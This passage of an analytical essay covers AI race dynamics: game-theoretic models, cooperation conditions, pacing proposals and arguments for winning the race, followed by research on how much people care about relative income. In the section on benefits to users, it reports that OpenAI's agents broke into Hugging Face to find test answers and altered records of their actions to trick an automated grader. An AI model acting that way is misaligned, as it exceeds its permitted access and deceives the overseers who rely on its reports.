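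| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows nothing about its position might win on skill alone, so it has a reason not to spoil that victory by cutting corners on safety. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks to catch up, and the strong ones take risks because they expect this. When every capability is public, two nearly equal teams will abandon almost all precautions.

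The danger also depends on m, which measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If m is 1 instead of 3, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50% chance of disaster even when they know neither team's capability, and a 67% chance when each knows its own capability or both teams' capabilities.

The effect of information is less regular than the table shows. With two teams, an m of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 56% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know each other's too. A race can therefore be safer when teams also know their rivals' capabilities than when they know only their own. Adding a third team can also reduce the risk slightly if enmity is below about one-seventh, skill counts for little and each team knows only its own capability. This is because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable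 than the best of two, and in this version more capable teams are more careful.

### Which assumptions drive the danger

The model's results depend on there being a single prize. If the second developer to finish could still build a good business, it would have less reason to gamble. Enmity of 1 is also an extreme assumption, because it makes a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster that ruins everyone.

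Enmity is how much more a developer values its own safe victory than a rival's, divided by how much more it values its own safe victory than a disaster. Suppose a developer values its own safe victory at 100, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at minus 900. Its enmity is then 100/1,000, or 0.1, and in the public version of the race a lead of 0.1 is enough for full safety. A developer that believed the worst warnings about AI would therefore be fairly careful even in a race. The danger comes from developers who think a disaster would be mild, or who think a particular rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster. Many American developers say something close to this second view about China.

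In the model, precautions also slow a developer down and bring it nothing in return. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he thinks precautions can help a company compete. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This "race to the top", as he calls it, gives developers some reason to be careful without any agreement, though the evidence is his own recollection. He also admits that a company has more influence on others when it leads the field, and that leading speeds the field up.

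Finally, in the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. That looks doubtful after the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model during a test, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. If a developer can cause serious harm before it wins, every team's carelessness matters, and a pact among the leaders protects people less.

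### What later models changed

In Armstrong's model, the most capable team always wins when capabilities are public, so a laggard matters only because the leader fears being overtaken. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe studied laggards more closely in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). A competitor that is behind will probably lose if it works carefully, so it has more to gain from taking risks.

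Suppose a laggard would win 10% of the time if it were careful, and 40% of the time if it took risks that made half of its wins end in disaster. If it places no value on its rival winning, it has reason to take those risks, because they double its chance of a safe victory from 10% to 20%. But they also expose everyone to a 20% chance of disaster, however careful the leader is. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a longer lead doesn't always make a race safer. The leader can be more careful when it is further ahead, but the laggard has more reason to gamble.

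In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that revealing capabilities may lead rivals to stop rushing if they learn that they are far apart. Rivals who learn that they are close may instead cut more corners. Under Armstrong's formula for the public race, at an enmity of 1, a lead of 1 or more eliminates the danger, but a lead of 0.1 makes disaster 90% likely.

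This matters for Amodei's first step because evaluators, who can make a pact believable by confirming how careful each company is, would also learn how capable its unreleased models are. If close rivals got that information, the race could get worse. It would be sensible for evaluators to publish their findings about precautions but not about capabilities, as far as the two can be separated.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that describes four possible outcomes of a two-player race. Both sides pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, both would like to pause but fear being cheated, and in Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and how sure the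 players are that the prize exists.

The employees' letter describes Trust, which is an assurance game. The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei's plan for China assumes Subversion, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from a rival he doesn't expect to stop. By the columnist's account, in the preprint, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, and a chip shortage doesn't end it. If that is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more for pacing than export controls. Amodei's own argument for the controls is that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

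### What makes cooperation likelier

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield asked what would lead developers to cooperate in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, but that these pressures may be too weak for AI, where outsiders bear much of the harm and find it hard to judge the risk. Developers then have a collective action problem, which means that all would gain from greater care but each has a reason to leave it to the others. Askell and her co-authors identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

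- high trust, when a developer is confident that the others will cooperate;
- shared upside, when everyone gains a lot if all cooperate;
- low exposure, when a developer loses little by cooperating alone;
- low advantage, when a developer gains little by exploiting others' cooperation;
- shared downside, when everyone does badly if nobody cooperates.

The students' dangerous contest shows how these conditions work together. In that contest, holding back was the better choice for anyone more than 60% sure that the rival would hold back too. Suppose two developers face the same payoffs. Raising the payoff for being left behind from 0 to 6 would, on its own, lower the required level of trust to 43%. Cutting only the payoff for racing alone, from 42 to 32, would lower it to 40%, and cutting only the payoff when both race, from 12 to 4, would lower it to one-third. A policy can therefore reduce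 the trust developers need in order to hold back, even if it can't make them trust each other.

Askell and her co-authors recommend correcting false beliefs about how competitive AI development is, doing joint research, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. Correcting false beliefs takes few resources and is easy to overlook. In an assurance game, two developers who each wrongly believe the other is determined to race will both race, although both would have preferred to stop.

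Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the obstacles are as large as people assume. She points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all warned of the race's dangers while supposedly being trapped in it, and asks why they couldn't simply discuss it and agree. This is a good question, because four people who know one another can usually settle more than millions of strangers can. But an agreement among the four would not bind Meta or any Chinese developer, and it might be illegal.

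Holland & Knight explain that a promise to slow development together could look like an agreement to restrict output, which American courts treat as illegal without asking whether it does any good. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding, even though they argued that price competition would endanger the public. Companies would be much safer legally if they agreed to fund safety research jointly and each chose its own timetable, but that would not stop the race. This is why Amodei wants government mediation or an exemption from competition law.

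The American Conservative calls the result a cartel, because strict rules would hurt new companies more than established ones like Anthropic. This is a fair warning about the details of any law, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The magazine's complaint about the evaluators is more damaging to the plan, because a pact that depends on trust needs evaluators who are honest and whom every rival believes. It reports that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

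Even trusted evaluators may not be able to measure the right thing. Amodei models his speed limit on SALT, the American and Soviet agreements to limit nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The objection is strongest for agreements with China, because evaluators working on site at American companies could see what the data centres were being used for.

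*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turns these ideas into proposals for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's answer would separate two of his reasons for rejecting a pause. One is the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first, a coordination problem that a universal agreement would remove. The other is the belief that AI brings great benefits and that careful companies can build it safely, which would limit how far he wanted to slow down even if everyone else agreed.

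*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about regulation within a country than about international restraint, but it is fairly pessimistic about both. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

### Competition after the AI is aligned

Slowing down together would give developers more time to make AI systems do what they intend. In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether that would be enough. Even if every AI faithfully serves its owner, owners who care only about growth and power may gain an advantage over those who spend some of their resources on living well, or who refuse to do certain things to win. Over a long period, this competition could select against good values. Carlsmith's extreme case is a group he calls locusts, who want only to consume as much of the universe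 as they can.

Small differences are enough if they last. If two groups start with equal wealth, and the first group's wealth grows by 5% a year while the second's grows by 4% because it spends more on the people alive today, the first will be 2.6 times as rich as the second after a century and about 120 times as rich after five centuries.

Carlsmith takes seriously the reply, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls strategy-stealing, that good people can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. They can save and expand now, and later use what they have gained to pursue what they value. If they do, their values don't put them at a disadvantage in the meantime. But this doesn't work for all values. A group that cares about the people alive today can't help them after they have died, and one that refuses to threaten others can't copy a rival that gains by threats.

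He worries about this but does not predict that goodness will lose. He is also wary of trying to prevent locusts from ever getting started, because that might require an authority strong enough to control everyone. Such an authority could fall into bad hands, with no competitors left to resist it.

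## The view that a developer or country should try to win the race

Some people accept that AI developers are racing and conclude that the right one should win. A company may consider itself more careful than its rivals, and a government may fear what a rival state would do with the technology. Others care less about who wins but want the race to continue, because they expect competition to benefit customers or suspect that a joint slowdown would mainly protect the companies in front.

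### A careful leader

A careful developer that drops out of a race doesn't stop it. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, and a win would end in disaster 10% of the time for the careful one and 40% of the time for the reckless one. If both race, the chance of disaster is 25%. If the careful one drops out, the chance rises to 40%, so even someone who wished there were no race might want the careful developer to stay in.

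But the careful developer's presence may also make everyone hurry. If the extra pressure raises the risk to 20% for the careful developer and 60% for the reckless one, the chance of disaster is 40% whether or not the careful one races. The argument therefore depends on how the careful developer behaves under pressure.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, applied the argument to countries in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He was writing about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and an intelligence explosion (very fast recursive self-improvement). He thought a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it at a dangerous moment, for instance by stopping for six months or moving much of its computing power to safety research. In his view, the United States could do this with a two-year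 lead, but with a two-month lead "we have no margin at all for safety".

Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems, and in return it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

This plan fails if the lead doesn't last or if the leader won't use it for safety. Companies have a commercial reason not to. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a frontier model earns back much of its enormous cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Companies' record so far is mixed. According to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in 2026, but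 both Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models that September.

The plan also assumes that the rival wouldn't slow down if the other side did. If it would, both sides could be careful without either having to win first.

### Falling behind a rival state

Aschenbrenner also argued that losing to an authoritarian state would be a disaster in itself. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated scientists might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. The winner might be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. A dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear coups or revolts,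 so his rule could become permanent.

The comparison depends on the leader being able to turn discoveries into working weapons almost as fast as it made them. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that many frictions could slow this down, but argued that the leader wouldn't need godlike weapons and that robots could build the factories.

The US administration makes a similar argument in less detail. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help deal with the risks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). In November he told CBS that if the United States didn't have the technology, China would, and that "China has no guardrails", as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports. He has since told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, according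 to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

The claim about guardrails is at least exaggerated. China pursues its own AI governance, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump's position is also less fixed than his slogans suggest. In the CBS interview, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't put the United States in second place.

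This argument succeeds only if losing would be worse than the extra risk that racing creates, and China is unwilling to slow down. Aschenbrenner called a treaty "fanciful". He accepted that the arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable, but said this was because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. Cheating on an AI treaty could win the race if a lead of a few months would be decisive.

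This argument is hard to combine with the one about a careful leader. A government that persuades its developers that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic gives them a reason to stay in the race, but it also increases enmity, as defined in Armstrong's model, and therefore the temptation to neglect safety.

### Benefits to users

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay published by his firm a16z, that competition makes the race a positive-sum game, in which the players gain more in total than if they had not competed. The owner of a new technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. Tesla, for example, started with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper models. Andreessen expected competing AI companies to cut prices in the same way, leaving customers with most of the value. In Andreessen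 and Girishankar (2026), he says that the largest effects are still to come and that regulation is among the main obstacles.

Competitors can also benefit from one another's work. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes this case for open models, which anyone can download and run. It points out that open-source software created a shared foundation that now supports most of the internet. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, 35 companies signed the letter, including Microsoft and Andreessen's firm.

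This argument doesn't require anyone to keep a lead, and it is stronger if nobody does. It can conflict with the aim of beating China. Newcomer's *High Stakes Battle Over China Policy* reports that more than 200 start-ups and investors have formed an alliance whose first campaign opposes a ban on Chinese open models. Many users fear that such a ban would raise their costs, so they have reason to want a strong Chinese competitor.

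The argument requires the danger to be small, or to fall mainly on careless companies. Andreessen thought it a "category error" to fear that AI would decide to kill people, because AI is code that people own and control and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He took misuse by criminals and hostile states seriously, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. The attack on Hugging Face makes his claim about control less reassuring. The American Conservative reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the site to look for answers to their test, then altered records of what they had done to trick the automated grader. The attack shows that software can escape its owner's control without being alive, though it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone.

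David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, argues that companies already have good reason to be careful. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he says they could face massive legal claims for a damaging cyberattack and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents, but no company can pay damages that exceed its assets, and the July attack harmed a company that had no say in OpenAI's precautions.

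Even if the danger is large, delaying AI means giving up some of its benefits. Suppose AI would bring benefits worth 100 units a year for the next 50 years, and a disaster at the start would destroy them all. Waiting a year would lose 100 of the 5,000 units, so it would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of disaster by at least about two percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if the disaster also killed people. Supporters of racing may therefore accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that a pause would make it much safer.

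### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

Andreessen compared campaigns for AI regulation to Prohibition in the 1920s, when Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because they could make money selling it illegally. He thought sincere campaigners similarly give cover to AI companies that want protection from competitors. As a recent example, he cited the American banking reform of 2010, whose supporters wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, but this is weaker evidence than he suggested, because several large banks had already grown by buying failing rivals during the financial crisis.

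People with quite different politics make the same charge. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites both Cory Doctorow, a writer highly critical of big technology companies, and Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner. *Ben Horowitz: The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses what would happen if a handful of companies came to dominate AI, and in it Horowitz defends open models as critical for competition. According to TechRadar, the US vice president, JD Vance, said the companies' appeal for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

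Smaller developers have the most to lose from an industry-wide freeze. David Bellamy, who works at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He says in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies made an illegal deal that will slow improvements to products the customers pay for.

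Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on who has to slow down. If everyone freezes, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind, but if a limit applies only to the most capable systems, the institute can catch up in about six months. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader chooses to stop when it gets too far ahead of safety research, and the follower keeps going until it catches up. Pacing of this kind would erase the leaders' advantage, whereas expensive rules for every developer would probably protect it.

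Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for permission, since he thinks their companies have a duopoly at the frontier. This is a fair test of their sincerity. But if others are only six months behind and the two companies stopped alone, someone else would build what they feared about six months later.

The critics have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Lawfare notes that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on his predictions. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, written by another investor, says that "everyone in this fight is self-interested". Andreessen himself said that attacking people's motives isn't enough. A slowdown that makes Anthropic richer could still be worth having if it prevents a catastrophe, so the charge of self-interest is decisive only if the danger is small or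 a fairer slowdown would work as well.

### How long leads last

A plan to win the race and then be careful depends on a lasting lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into one capabilities index. In its 2026 data, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, slightly less than the two months that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no margin for safety.

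These figures measure how long leaders stay in front, but not how far ahead they are. They are also weak evidence about models that companies keep for their own use, where a lead could be longer. And the top place could pass between American companies while the United States stayed ahead of China throughout. The data are therefore strong evidence against a company's plan to win and then slow down, but weaker evidence against a country's.

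China's position seems to have improved since Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024. He thought then that its models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies, but he saw a clear way for it to catch up. It had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thought poor security made American research easy to steal. In July 2026, according to Newcomer, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was seriously competitive with American frontier models on tests and price, though some of the results came from its developer.

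The US government is trying to extend the country's lead by restricting access to computing power. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that a new rule would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain an American licence before giving foreign customers access to advanced chips. Andreessen's essay gives a reason to doubt that such measures can work for long. He argued against a ban on AI by calling it the easiest material in the world to obtain, since it consists of mathematics and code, and predicted that it would be everywhere. If he is right, nobody, including the United States, can expect to keep a large lead, even though he urged the country to win.

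A short lead could matter more once AI does much of the research. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of another, and automating research makes progress ten times faster. The leader automates first and makes 20 months' worth of ordinary progress before the follower can do the same. The gap in capability is then ten times larger, although the follower is still only two months behind. Aschenbrenner thought that a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from much more capable ones, and that this might be enough for a decisive military advantage.

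This reply is a reason to think winning might be worth more, but the leader still gets no extra time to be careful. If the leader pauses for two months, the follower still catches up. The pause becomes more useful only if AI also speeds up safety research, in which case the leader could do 20 months' worth of that research in two months. Sacks says that OpenAI and Anthropic claim their lead is already widening because AI is helping to build its successors. Epoch's count ends in June, so it can't be used to check whether they are right.

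### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. Such talk encourages governments and companies to hurry and to see one another's progress as a threat, and it leaves less room for discussing how to manage the technology. It may also start a real race, which would bring neglect of safety and a risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI in ways that encourage cooperation instead.

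During the Cold War, for example, John F. Kennedy warned in his 1960 presidential campaign of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. American satellites soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build about a thousand new ones, and the Soviet Union later built up its own force. Richard Hanania raises a similar worry about AI in the title of his essay on Aschenbrenner, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*.

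Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to notice the race, whatever anyone called it, because of dramatic improvements in AI, soaring revenues and the construction of trillion-dollar computing clusters. China also regards restrictions on chips as hostile acts, and gentler language would not change that.

Both sides can be right, depending on the game. Talk doesn't change the players' best choice in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can decide whether they race in an assurance game. In the students' dangerous contest, holding back made sense only for a player more than 60% confident that the rival would too. A speech that lowered one player's confidence from 70% to 50% would be enough to start a race that neither wanted.

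If the United States and China are in an assurance game, Trump's language is therefore harmful. He has said that the United States is first, China is second and "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). The same article reports that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails", without giving details. Xi has said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Friendly statements are also easy to make, so they are weak evidence that China would hold back.

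### The same payoffs and different expectations

Aschenbrenner agrees with supporters of pacing about many things. He thinks that superintelligence could be catastrophic, that a close race would be the most dangerous kind, and that developers may need to slow down at critical moments. Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's fear of being cheated, so he wants any agreement with China to be either verifiable or narrow.

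People who agree about the danger and the prize can still reach opposite conclusions about whether to compete, because they disagree about what the rival will do. In the students' dangerous contest, someone who is 80% sure that the rival will hold back can expect 40 from holding back and 36 from competing. Someone who is only 30% sure can expect 15 from holding back and 21 from competing.

Fudenberg and Koh show that the same thing can happen in a race that lasts years. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below the maximum speed of development. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller amount.

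Suppose that developing at full speed adds 50 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth, that a rival at full speed takes away 30, and that safety research can keep up with development at half speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year until a disaster, whereas if both go at half speed, their profits grow by 10% a year without danger. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk doesn't depend on how far the leader is ahead of safety research, both firms are better off going at half speed if racing carries more than about a 10% risk of disaster a year.

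But if the rival will race regardless, a firm that drops to half speed gives up 25 points of growth and at best removes the danger. So it keeps racing unless the risk is above about 25% a year. If the risk is between 10% and 25%, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so racing and pacing are both stable.

Susan Rice, who was national security adviser under President Obama, shares the racers' aims but not their expectations. WKAR reports that she wants America to win the race if it can do so safely, but favours a negotiated freeze with China until both governments can make sure that AI will not escape human control. Aschenbrenner would presumably change his mind about treaties if he thought China would keep one.

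Andreessen thinks a developer should go ahead even if it is certain that its rivals would stop, because he sees the danger as negligible and believes faster progress benefits everyone. Trump has at times dismissed the danger too. In September he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Financial Express, though by November he was calling the risks manageable. Evidence that China would hold back is a reason to slow down only for someone who takes the risks seriously.

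## How much people care about relative standing

The dispute over competitive preferences matters only if people hold them strongly. If people care little about rank, then envy and pride will hardly affect a machine's total, whatever weight it gives them, and Frank's tax would have little waste to correct. Contests over scarce things, like the students' university place, would continue even then. To find out how much people care about rank, researchers have asked them to choose between imaginary societies, studied how their happiness varies with what others earn, looked at what they buy when a neighbour gets richer, and let them pay to make others poorer. These methods measure different things, and their results don't always agree.

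### Choices between imaginary societies

The best-known survey comes from Sara Solnick and David Hemenway's *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students, teachers and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds in which a dollar buys the same amount. In one, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead. But when offered either two weeks of holiday while others had one, or four weeks while others had eight, fewer than one in five chose the shorter holiday.

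The Overcoming Bias blog post *Mea Culpa*, which collects such results, lists physical attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional items in that survey. In a second survey, published in 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found that health and safety were among the least positional items, and that answers were more positional for public goods than for private ones. The finding on public goods counts against an argument economists often make alongside Frank's, that governments should spend more on public goods because people don't compare them. If people want their neighbourhood's playground to be better than the next neighbourhood's, towns can also waste money on rivalry.

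Surveys in other countries have found a similar pattern, with some exceptions. In a representative Swedish sample, Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues (2007) found that income and cars were highly positional, while leisure and car safety were much less so. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption*, a study of students in Costa Rica by Francisco Alpizar and colleagues, found that people also compare holidays and insurance, which earlier writers had thought almost free of rivalry. Results from poor countries are more mixed. Findings also differ on who cares most. One survey cited by Overcoming Bias found stronger concern among women, but the 2005 survey found no significant effect of age, gender or income.

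These answers had no consequences for the respondents. Some people may hide their envy, while others may think about rank only because the question mentions it. The choices are also extreme, since few people have to decide between earning twice as much as everyone else and half as much. Solnick's later work suggests a milder wish. According to the University of Vermont, where she teaches, Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". Two neighbours still cannot both satisfy that wish.

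A more serious problem is that a positional answer need not come from envy. *The Environment as a Non-Positional Good* (Legal Planet, 2010) discusses research in which people preferred a $300,000 house in a city where the median was $200,000 to a $400,000 house in a city where the median was $600,000. The article suggests that many parents simply want a place in one of the better schools, and not every child can be above average. The income question has the same weakness, because respondents may accept that prices are the same and still suspect that people earning $200,000 will get all the best-located houses. In that case, a machine that disregarded envy would have no reason to discount their answer.

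### Neighbours' earnings and happiness

In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer studied reported happiness instead of hypothetical choices. He matched survey answers from about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, to average earnings in the areas where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings had about the same effect on happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, this means that if everyone in an area earned 10% more, they would be about as happy as before.

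Because Luttmer had two interviews with each person, he could check that the result didn't come just from unhappy people moving to rich areas. The effect was also stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours, as one would expect if comparison caused it. But people weren't randomly assigned to neighbourhoods, and his "neighbourhoods" contained at least 100,000 people. Richer areas are also usually more expensive, so a given income may buy less there. That would make people worse off even if they never compared themselves with anyone.

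People can also be pleased when others' incomes rise, because they take it as a sign that their own will rise too. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, drivers in the stationary lane are pleased at first, because they expect to move soon. They become angry only if they don't. Claudia Senik (2008) found that when others like them earned more, people were less satisfied in western Europe but more satisfied in post-communist Europe and the United States. People who don't seem to envy higher earners may therefore still envy them, but with enough hope for their own incomes to outweigh the envy.

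*Reference Income & Well-Being*, an unsigned analysis of 2.1 million Gallup interviews from 2008 to 2017, finds a much smaller effect than Luttmer did. People rated their lives on a ladder, usually numbered from 0 to 10. Middle earners rated their lives 0.13 steps lower in the richest tenth of American counties than in the poorest tenth. Low earners rated theirs 0.06 steps higher in the rich counties, and high earners' ratings were about the same in both. The analysis is unweighted and compares places that differ in many ways besides income, so it is weak evidence about causes. Still, an effect as large as Luttmer's should show up more clearly in so many interviews.

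### Colleagues' pay

An experiment at the University of California gives stronger evidence about causes. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salary of every state employee online. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of staff at three campuses about the website. A few days later they surveyed all staff at those campuses. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from about 20% to almost 50%. On the one campus where the researchers asked, 87% of these new users had looked up colleagues in their own department.

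The researchers describe a worker's satisfaction as

S = u(w) + v(w − m)

where w is the worker's own pay, m is typical pay among close colleagues, u is the value of the pay itself and v is the feeling that comes from the comparison. The email changed what people knew about m but left w alone, so any change in satisfaction should come from v. If people care about relative pay, the email should upset the low-paid. If they only treat colleagues' pay as a sign of what they might earn later, it should please them.

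The email lowered an index of satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation among people paid below the median for their department and type of job. The share of this group who said they were very likely to look for another job rose by 4.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth. The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter, and a person's rank predicted them better than the size of the pay gap. People paid above the median showed no significant change.

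A tenth of a standard deviation is small, but many people who got the email never visited the site. If the whole effect came from the 28% or so who looked because of the email, the effect on them was about 3.6 times as large. Card and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because the people who cared most about relative pay were probably the most likely to look.

Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and those who had received the email were slightly less likely to answer. To check for bias, the researchers sent some people a similar email about a site that listed only top administrators' pay. This email reduced responses by about as much but had no significant effect on low-paid employees' satisfaction, so the real email's effect probably came from colleagues' salaries. Evidence on what people did later is weaker. Two to three years on, the lowest-paid quarter of those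 emailed were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

The experiment also can't separate envy from a sense of injustice. One of the three questions in the satisfaction index was whether the department set pay fairly, and an employee who discovers that she earns less for the same work has reason to complain even if she doesn't care about rank. Her disappointment also doesn't prove that she learned nothing useful, since she may now expect a higher salary eventually but resent having to fight for it.

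If the pattern holds elsewhere, comparison lowers the satisfaction of those behind more than it raises the satisfaction of those ahead. Suppose Alice and Bob each put a weight of 0.5 on the gap in well-being when behind and none when ahead, and Bob is behind. Their total satisfaction is then 1.5 times his well-being plus 0.5 times hers, so moving 10 units from Alice to Bob raises the total by 10 as long as he remains behind. A machine that counted every preference would favour whoever had less. In Russell's formula, by contrast, the envy of two equally envious people cancels out.

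But some people seem to enjoy being ahead. When Card and colleagues compared professors with others across the campus, they found that the email made the better-paid ones significantly more satisfied. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29% after Norway's tax records became easily searchable online in 2001. We can't tell from the wider gap how much better the rich felt or how much worse the poor felt, so we can't tell whether total happiness fell.

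Pay comparisons also affect how hard people work. Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2022) corrected what 2,060 employees of a large company believed about other people's salaries. When employees learned that their colleagues earned 10% more than they had thought, they worked 9.4% fewer hours. When they learned the same about their managers, they worked 1.5% more hours. This supports Hirschman's point, because employees might earn a manager's salary themselves after a promotion. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) reports that professional athletes paid below the average performed worse as the gap widened. That evidence isn't experimental, and the link might arise because clubs hold back the pay of players whose form they expect to decline.

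### Lottery winners next door

A neighbour's lottery win is useful for studying relative standing because it gives people no information about their own prospects. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the people there who bought tickets. A postcode has 19 households on average. In a typical winning postcode, about a third of households receive the equivalent of eight months' income and the rest get nothing. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) compared both winners and their neighbours with people in other postcodes.

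The neighbours spent more on cars and on renovating the outside of their homes, both of which the whole street can see. But Kuhn and colleagues found that the neighbours were no less happy six months after the draw.

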